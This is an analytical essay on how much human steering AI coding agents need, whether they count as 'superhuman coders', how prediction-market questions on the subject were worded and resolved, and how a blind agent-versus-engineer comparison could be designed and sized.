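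The amount of steering an agent needs is informative only when compared with what a strong engineer would need for the same task, given the same documents and the same right to ask questions. An agent that needed no more steering than the engineer would have a good claim to the credit an engineer normally gets.

Steering has to be compared per task, because agents are fast. Suppose a strong engineer finishes one task a day and needs 15 minutes of a colleague's time, while an agent finishes eight tasks a day and needs 10 minutes for each. The agent needs a third less steering per task, but its supervisor spends 80 minutes a day on it and may well feel that it can't be left alone. OpenAI's researchers are in a similar position. In October, their agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. That is close to the working hours of six full-time employees,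 whose manager would also spend much of the day answering questions.

### How OpenAI counts interventions

The most detailed public figures on how often people step in come from OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, and the agent may have needed much less time.

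No one at OpenAI could read all these sessions, so the company used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts other agents' work. For each session, the classifier infers what the researcher wanted, estimates how long a person would have needed, looks for evidence of the outcome and checks whether the researcher stepped in. Suppose a researcher asks for a script that loads training data faster. If the new script runs and the researcher keeps using it, the classifier can record a success. If the researcher closes the session without commenting, the outcome is uncertain.

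OpenAI's charts leave out the uncertain cases, a limitation that The Rundown AI pointed out at the time. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which gives the success rate without any intervention. From March to October, this rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are shares of all tasks in each range, whereas the September figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded unaided at 35% of the longer tasks in October, and more than half of all successes on those tasks still involved an intervention, then agents succeeded at more than 70% of them in total. This is only a rough guess, since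 the periods differ and OpenAI had updated its method.

The unaided rate mostly reflects corrections made while the agent is working. If a researcher spends an hour writing instructions that settle the approach and warn of every likely mistake, and the agent then succeeds without interruption, the success counts as unaided. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by learning to write better instructions, without any change in the agents. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed one, because the researcher may have changed the goal or wanted to save ten minutes. Both a one-word reply and a complete redesign count as an intervention.

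Changes in what people delegate can distort the trend even more. OpenAI estimates that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving. Suppose agents had succeeded at these rates all year, and researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If monitoring rose from 10% of tasks in March to 40% in October, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% (0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%) to about 47%. The agents would seem to have improved by half, although only the mix of tasks had changed.

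Success rates can also understate agents' progress, because people may hand over harder work as they come to trust agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures can't isolate the improvement in the agents. The figures are still good evidence that agents completed a larger share of the work they received in October than in March.

The classifier's mistakes are another problem, especially when success is rare. If it mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, it would report a success rate of 13% when the true rate was about 4%, because it would count many failures as successes. It would report 35% when the true rate was about 31%. These errors would make the improvement since March look smaller than it was.

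The 25% success rate for inference and serving code is the most relevant result for coding. It counts only successes without human intervention, so Udinmwen overstates the case by describing the other 75% as failures. Some of those may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. The result is still poor for a supposedly superhuman coder. This kind of code has to be fast as well as correct, and the people who know the hardware may not have written down everything the agent needed to know.

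In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", the word Karpathy had used for agents' code a year earlier. A success rate doesn't capture these complaints. Code can work and still be slop, as the maintainers who rejected working changes found. If researchers have to clean it up afterwards, the classifier may record an unaided success for a task that a person finished.

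### How much help people need

A success rate of 35% or an intervention in half of successful tasks would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had also published the same figures for human engineers. A new engineer who spends most of a day on a task for a researcher will probably ask a question or hear an objection, which counts as an intervention by OpenAI's standard, while a strong engineer who knows the project might need none.

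OpenAI has indirect evidence that researchers need a good deal of help. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could ask what was wrong with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over this troubleshooting. Before that, researchers needed their colleagues' help often enough for teams to set aside time for it, and nobody took this as proof that they weren't real researchers.

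An early experiment by METR compared people and agents without steering. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes 71 attempts by 61 machine-learning experts at seven realistic research tasks, under conditions equivalent to those for agents. All the agents scored higher than the people when given two hours per task, but with eight hours the people scored higher than the best agents and were still improving rapidly. The people's greater gains from extra time suggest that they were better at correcting their own course.

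The agents in that experiment used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's models, so the eight-hour result no longer shows how well agents perform. The experiment also measured only what engineers and agents could do without help. An engineer who needed one question answered and an agent that needed ten corrections would both have failed. To measure how much steering each needs, the researchers would have had to let both ask for help and record how much they used.

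### Where people still decide

AI research involves much more than coding, and people may be steering the parts that a coder wouldn't be responsible for. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by the six stages of AI research in a scheme from Epoch AI. The table combines the scheme with OpenAI's reports.

| Stage | What it includes | Agents and people at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People set the priorities and ask agents for very little high-level planning |
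| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Both have contributed important ideas to recent models |
| Build | Code and datasets | Code was the largest use of agents in January 2026, and has grown since |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware and serving | Agents monitor training runs, with 79% unaided success |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Agents do more than in January, but people judge which results to pursue |
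| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Agents do more than in January |

OpenAI measured the use of agents by counting the tokens they produced, which makes short but important work look negligible. An agent might write 200,000 tokens of code to carry out a decision that takes 50 tokens to state, so high-level planning would be a tiny share of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence that agents don't do all of this planning.

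A narrow coder works mainly in the "build" stage. A broad coder also writes the engineering specifications in the "design" stage and repairs what breaks during a run. Choosing which experiments matter takes research taste, which is not part of either definition, and *AI 2027* doesn't require it of a superhuman coder. So it isn't evidence against OpenAI's agents as coders when people there decide which results to pursue, but it is when people have to write the specifications or fix the code.

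Humans may not remain the only source of research ideas for long. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers said that humans came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure of steering: how much of AI research and development AI performs. It uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works entirely on its own). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

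IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The index then weights tasks by how much human working time they take. Claude may be lenient when judging Claude, but leniency alone can't easily explain the growth since February unless the judge became more lenient over those months.

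Level 4 also describes the position of most employed engineers. They get a broad request, do most of the work themselves and answer to a supervisor. An agent that never got beyond level 4 could therefore be an excellent coder, and it would be unfair to demand level 5 of agents when hardly any employee works at it. The index doesn't measure how closely people have to supervise the 26%. The description could fit both a supervisor who glances at the result once a day and one who rewrites a tenth of it.

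### The automated research intern

The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is one milestone that allows for steering. The technology site Gear Live (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result itself. It also points out that the definition covers only well-defined tasks that last days rather than months, with a person directing the work.

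The definition doesn't require a particular success rate. In October, the month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and they presumably did worse on tasks of several days. That doesn't contradict the announcement, because an intern may have help. But a system that finished a three-day task after twenty corrections would fit the definition as well as one that needed none.

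The superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* forecast has to meet a much higher standard for coding than the research intern, which doesn't have to be faster than a person or as good as the company's best engineer at anything. OpenAI could therefore have a research intern without having a superhuman coder. The intern's job is broader in one respect, though, since research tasks can include analysing results as well as writing code.

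OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A superhuman coder would not necessarily qualify, because it could leave the choice of goal entirely to people, while the automated researcher would need to make part of that choice itself.

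OpenAI's evidence of progress in September also included how much its agents ran, which by mid-August was 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much science. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. An agent that spends six hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total runtime as an agent that spends six hours on a good idea.

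### Whether steering is a coding skill

If steering an agent takes a programmer's knowledge, the person steering has done some of the coding without typing any of it. Telling Claude to put a synchronise command in the session's queue was a design decision that required understanding the program. By contrast, anyone who had played Willison's strategy game could have told Claude that it was not fun enough. One way to divide the credit is to ask whether someone who knows the hotel business but can't program could have sent the same messages. If so, the agent did all the coding, even in the broad sense.

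It is hard to find out whether experienced programmers steer agents better. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described one task for which they had used AI and how they had checked the result. More than half had run the code, but few had used automated tests or asked another person to review it. Experienced programmers checked in much the same ways as less experienced ones, though they trusted themselves more than the AI, while less experienced programmers trusted the AI more.

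This is weaker evidence against the value of experience than it seems, because Eisty recorded how people checked the code, which doesn't show whether they found the errors. Two people can run the same program and look at the same chart, and only one may notice that the result is impossible.

People seem to step in more often when a task requires more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for instance to have it check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. This may be because the model does worse on such requests or because the scientists have more to add. Most of the messages weren't about code, since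 reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Kahn had interpreted a similar gap in August as a sign that only a few people were comfortable running many agents at once. But by October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. Spending alone doesn't show whether the heaviest users are the best at steering agents, have work that is easy to divide among them, or are wasteful.

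A direct test would give people with different amounts of programming experience the same agent and the same tasks, then compare the results. The website experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* found that people who had an agent write their code understood it less well, so the test should also run long enough to show whether participants get worse at steering. Engineers who steer well today mostly learned to program by writing code themselves. If steering depends on that experience, a company that stops providing it may run out of people who can steer well while its agents still need them.

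## Which parts of the disagreement are about words, and which tests would decide the rest

New evidence about speed, design or steering will not settle an argument between people who mean different things by "coder". The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the tree always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

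### Banning the word

People often can't define their own terms, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions. The two sides stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that matters to the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was probably only verbal. He makes an exception for concepts so basic that nobody could state the disagreement without them, as might happen with "good" in a language with no other moral terms, but "coder" is hardly that basic.

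Without the words "coder", "coding" and "superhuman", three people in the December 2025 exchange would be making claims that could all be true of the same agent at the same time. The reader who thought superhuman coders had arrived would say that Cherny gets production-ready code sooner from Claude than by writing it himself. The commenter with the long task lists would say that Claude does weeks of implementation in a few hours once it has a design. The software engineer would say that Claude needs somebody to choose the architecture and the abstractions.

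Someone in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* then explained that they had understood "coder" as "specifically the job of writing code", and added that AI was clearly not reliable at system design yet. That ended the argument about design, since both sides now agreed that Claude couldn't do it reliably.

The engineer replied that system design had not been the main point, which was that Claude Opus 4.5 could not produce *or follow* a simple plan for a feature in a mid-sized program on its own. Whether an agent reliably carries out an agreed plan is an empirical question, and the reports conflicted. One person had watched Claude work through long lists unaided, while the other had watched it drop a step that same day.

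In a variant of his method, the "subscript gambit", Chalmers replaces the disputed word with two new ones. Here, a coder₁ would implement a settled plan, and a coder₂ would also design the software. In December everyone who mentioned design agreed that Claude was not a superhuman coder₂, but they disagreed about coder₁. Chalmers would call this dispute partly verbal, because agreeing on the facts would not necessarily have ended it. They would all have said Claude was not a superhuman coder if they had agreed that it dropped too many steps. But even if they had agreed that it never dropped one, the engineer would not have called it a superhuman coder until it could design software.

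The method also works on the word "reliably". Suppose an agent carries out 98% of the steps in its plans correctly. A list of 50 steps will contain one mistake on average, and only 36% of such lists will have none. Someone who compares the result with weeks of typing will be amazed, while someone whose users lose their results because of the one missing step will conclude that the agent can't follow a plan. Nobody in the exchange had counted the mistakes, so the two reports may not have conflicted. In a February 2026 post reproduced in Willison (2026), Karpathy credited the newer models with "long-term coherence and tenacity" on large tasks, but he gave no failure rate either.

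One reader announced that superhuman coders were already here. Other people under the same post forecast later dates, but they used the term in the sense of *AI 2027*, so their forecasts did not contradict that claim. The post's author calculated that if agents' time horizon kept doubling every five months, agents would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability in April 2029. Another commenter thought METR's data pointed to 2028 or 2030, depending on which trend continued.

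### Where the label has consequences

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) observes that the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. But Chalmers points out that words sometimes matter. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and the parties to a contract may have to decide what counts as fulfilling it. He also imagines a prize that pays only if a philosophical term has a particular meaning.

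A company's safety commitments can work like such a contract. METR (2025) noted that AI developers already treat the automation of AI research as a capability to monitor and prepare for. Suppose a company promises stricter security once its models are "superhuman coders". The company may already have to act if the term means coder₁, but may have years left if it means the SC of *AI 2027*, with its thousands of very fast agents. The managers who would have to pay for the security would also interpret the term, so the promise would constrain them little unless it specifies a test.

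Predictions have the same problem. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into testable claims. By its criteria, the prediction is clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot fully or almost fully automate AI research, most remote scientific work at companies, or most remote office jobs. The essay also worked backwards to earlier milestones, so the prediction can be checked before then. To stay on course, AI would need to be able to automate almost all research engineering by December 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Although these are not Anthropic's agents, the result suggests that the milestone has slipped.

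The essay doesn't use the share of AI-written code as a milestone, because in autumn 2025 AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff committed, but staff reported that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

The label also affects hiring decisions. A company that stops recruiting engineers because it has heard that agents are superhuman coders may have bought a coder₁. It would then be short of people who can decide questions such as which time zone applies when a guest in Tokyo cancels a room in Zurich.

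Careful definitions don't fully solve this. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the subscript gambit assumes we control what our words mean. Forecasters can define "superhuman coder" precisely, but most people who come across the phrase will never read the definition.

### Questions that changed after people had bet on them

Prediction markets come close to Chalmers's imaginary prize. On the website Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the person who wrote a question usually decides the answer. One Manifold question, *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, is about programming skill and has a deadline of January 2027. At first it was about individual coding tasks, and its creator would answer Yes if no economically valuable coding task remained that a person could do and an AI could not. One unsaturated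 benchmark with a task that a human can complete would be enough for a No.

One trader thought the question would probably resolve Yes without explosive progress in AI following. The creator replied that *AI 2027* compares agents with professional developers, and on April 12, 2025 the criteria changed. An agent now had to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing architecture and monitoring running systems. As a result, people who had bet a few days earlier were now betting on a different event. The trader thought the change was right but that the original criteria had not implied it.

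The new wording also exempts technical work specific to AI research. But *AI 2027*, the scenario the market is named after, defines its superhuman coder (SC) by that kind of coding, and by speed and cost, which the market leaves out. The market would therefore still resolve No if a company had an SC that couldn't keep a hotel site running.

The creator plans to resolve the market on February 1, 2027, and No is likely under either wording. Under the original wording, the best agent's score of 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 would probably be enough for a No. The market's price fell from 40% at an early stage to 8% in a later snapshot from Accrue's *Richard Branman* page, which tracks the creator's markets. The change in wording doesn't explain that fall, because the 40% price already reflected it.

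Within two weeks, two people applied different standards to Claude Opus 4.5, and one called it a superhuman coder while the other decided that it was not yet an entry-level one. The second person had created another Manifold question, *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, which described what a new graduate does: take a task in ordinary language, edit the code, write tests, submit pull requests and discuss requirements with managers. The creator resolved it No on January 6, 2026, ten days after Cherny posted his totals. The creator wrote that it felt "incredibly close", but that giving Claude Code a junior developer's work and then only reviewing the result wasn't useful. A trader objected that usefulness was not the written standard, and that three AI models had given answers favouring Yes. The creator answered that traders had had almost four years to request clarifications.

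The trader was right about the text. An agent can go through every step of that loop and still need so much checking that nobody wants to employ it.

People who write prediction-market questions often have to change the wording of a claim because the original can't be tested. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* adds "reasonably" to a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus, because nobody can show that a program of 10,000 lines has no bugs. A set of Manifold questions about *AI 2027* replaces "AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree" with an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. The new wording is easier to judge but means something different, since a degree doesn't teach everything a junior engineer does at work.

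The Metaculus forecasting question *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) is an early example of a title that overstated what its resolution would mean. The median forecast was November 2026. The question resolved in July 2021, more than five years earlier, but people went on programming for a living.

Questions about coding contests are easier to settle because they cover a much smaller part of programming. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, by RyanBeck (2024) on Metaculus, resolved No five days after the year ended. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required a rating above 3985, the best human's rating at the end of 2024, when the best AI had 2727. Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* also limited the AI to $80 worth of computing per contest, so that it could not win by doing the work of a large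 team.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* is about how much longer people will go on coding after a model solves the current software engineering benchmarks, so it doesn't treat a benchmark as a substitute for the job.

### A test for each definition

Each definition needs its own test, and some of the necessary data don't exist yet or exist only inside AI companies.

| Definition | Deciding test | Threshold | Missing data |
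|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow coder | Agents and experts implement the same settled specifications, and hidden tests check the programs | Agents succeed at least as often as the experts, and sooner | Experts' success rates and times on large programs |
| Contest programmer | Supervised contests against the top-ranked people, with equal time and a spending limit | Agents exceed the best human's rating | Current agents' results against top professionals under such rules |
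| Unsteered pull requests that pass review | Maintainers review changes by agents and by colleagues without knowing who wrote which | Maintainers accept the agents' first attempts at least as often as the colleagues' | Blind reviews of late-2026 agents on large changes |
| Broad software engineer | Agents and leading engineers build from the same short briefs, and maintainers compare the results and look after them for a year | Maintainers prefer the agents' versions, which cost no more to maintain | A year of maintenance costs for matched versions |
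| SC | The company times its agents and its best engineer on the same AI-research coding tasks, and counts the agents that 5% of its compute can run | 30 agents per research engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best one | The best engineer's times, and the compute that each agent needs |
| AC | For several months, one group has engineers but no AI, and another has agents but no engineers | The agents' group produces more of value | The output of agents that no engineer directs |

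The test for the narrow coder is the closest to being ready. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet, and hidden tests compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. The original program's behaviour fully specifies what the copy should do. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need months for the hardest tasks, but it has not measured this. Without measured human results, a perfect score would show that the agent can do the job but not how much better it is than a person.

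Tasks from real projects are harder to use because their specifications are rarely settled. OpenAI notes that open-source issues were starting points for long conversations between people, and that a project's tests often check for one particular solution. A good program can fail those tests because its author made a different but equally sensible choice.

### A blind comparison in full

The test for the broad software engineer has to cover requirements, design and maintenance together. One version could work as follows.

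The owners of real programs write 194 short briefs, such as "Let guests cancel a booking online." Each should take an expert about two days. For every brief, one agent and one leading engineer each get a copy of the program and its documentation. Each may send the owner up to ten questions through an intermediary, so the owner doesn't know who is asking. Both have two working days, and the agent may use as much computing as the engineer's pay would buy. The engineers work without AI, since otherwise the test would compare an agent with a human-AI team.

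A maintainer of the program then receives both versions in random order and must choose one to merge and look after. A maintainer who could accept or reject each version separately might reject both, which would provide no comparison. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged.

The number of briefs depends on how small a difference the test should detect. If maintainers have no preference, they will choose the agent's version about 50% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 60%. The number of pairs required is

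*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level, which means that when there is no real preference, the test will wrongly find one, in either direction, one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the test will detect a true rate of 60% four times out of five. The agent's version would have to win about 111 of the 194 comparisons for the result to be significant. Detecting a true rate of 55% would take 783 pairs, and detecting a rate of 70% would take 47.

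These figures assume that every pair is independent, which isn't quite true if each engineer does ten briefs. If results from the same engineer have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many pairs, or about 280, and therefore 28 engineers. They would spend 560 working days on the briefs, which would cost a little over $1.1 million at $2,000 a day.

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, far less than the best chess programs have over the best players. It also doesn't show that the agent beats each of the 28 engineers. The results for individual engineers would mean little, because an agent exactly as good as one of them would win at least eight of their ten comparisons about once in 18 tries.

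Reviewers can also like code that causes trouble later. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents added significantly more redundant code to projects than people did, but that reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions about the agents' pull requests. So the comparison continues for a year. The organisers choose 50 of the pairs at random and keep both versions running. Every three months they request the same change to both, assign each to a randomly chosen programmer who hasn't seen the other version, and record the hours and the faults. The 400 changes take another 200 working days if each takes half a day.

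Existing records can't replace this year of maintenance, though some show better results for agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five agents with similar human ones and found that projects reverted those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those from people. But people choose which work to give an agent, and may have given Codex the safer jobs. Giving both sides the same briefs removes that explanation. The five agents also differed a good deal, so a result for one would not apply to all.

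### What could go wrong

Recruiting the engineers may be the hardest part. Many developers turned down METR's second productivity trial because they didn't want to do even half of their work without AI, and this test would take each engineer about four weeks. Those who accept may be the least busy, or the most eager to prove a point. The best engineers at AI companies could hardly take part without their employers' consent. Some engineers may also be out of practice at coding without AI, in which case the agent would be compared with weaker engineers than those of 2024.

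Reviewers may recognise the agent's code. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), developers list the signs they look for, such as emojis in comments, a comment for every step, and wordiness. One said that five minutes with a change of one or two thousand lines was enough to tell. Measurements support some of this. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more comments in AI-written files, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes generated code as more compact and more alike than human code.

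Recognition matters because many reviewers treat AI and human authors differently. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared agents' and humans' changes to the files that describe a company's servers and networks. Within the same project, the merge rate for agents' changes was 4 percentage points lower than for humans' when the agent's involvement was not disclosed, and 10 points lower when it was. Disclosure may not explain all of the difference between those two gaps, since people who disclose may also submit different work.

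The organisers could run both versions through the same formatting program and remove emojis. They should keep the comments, because good comments help make a program easy to maintain. It would be better to ask maintainers, after they have chosen a version, to guess which one the agent wrote. If they guess right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they do much better, the organisers can show other reviewers the same pairs with author labels, half of them false, and measure how much the label alone changes their choices.

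The maintainers also shouldn't write to the authors before choosing. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests are commands to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. A maintainer who can issue commands and see how quickly they take effect will soon know whether the author is a person or an agent.

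Careless reviewing would make a real difference harder to detect. If maintainers effectively choose at random for a fifth of the pairs, a true preference of 60% shows up as 58%, and the test needs 305 pairs instead of 194, before any allowance for engineers who do several briefs. Having two maintainers judge each pair and a third settle disagreements would help, but it would take more of their time.

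The agent will be out of date before the year ends, as Claude Opus 4.5 is now. If the organisers keep the briefs, the owners' answers and the engineers' versions secret, a new agent can attempt the same briefs, and only the reviewing and the maintenance have to be repeated. The organisers could also request the four later changes within a few weeks instead of over a year, although programmers would then have less time to forget how the code works. Even without a repeat, if the old agent won, its successors probably would too, but a loss would be much weaker evidence about the agents on sale by the time the results came out.
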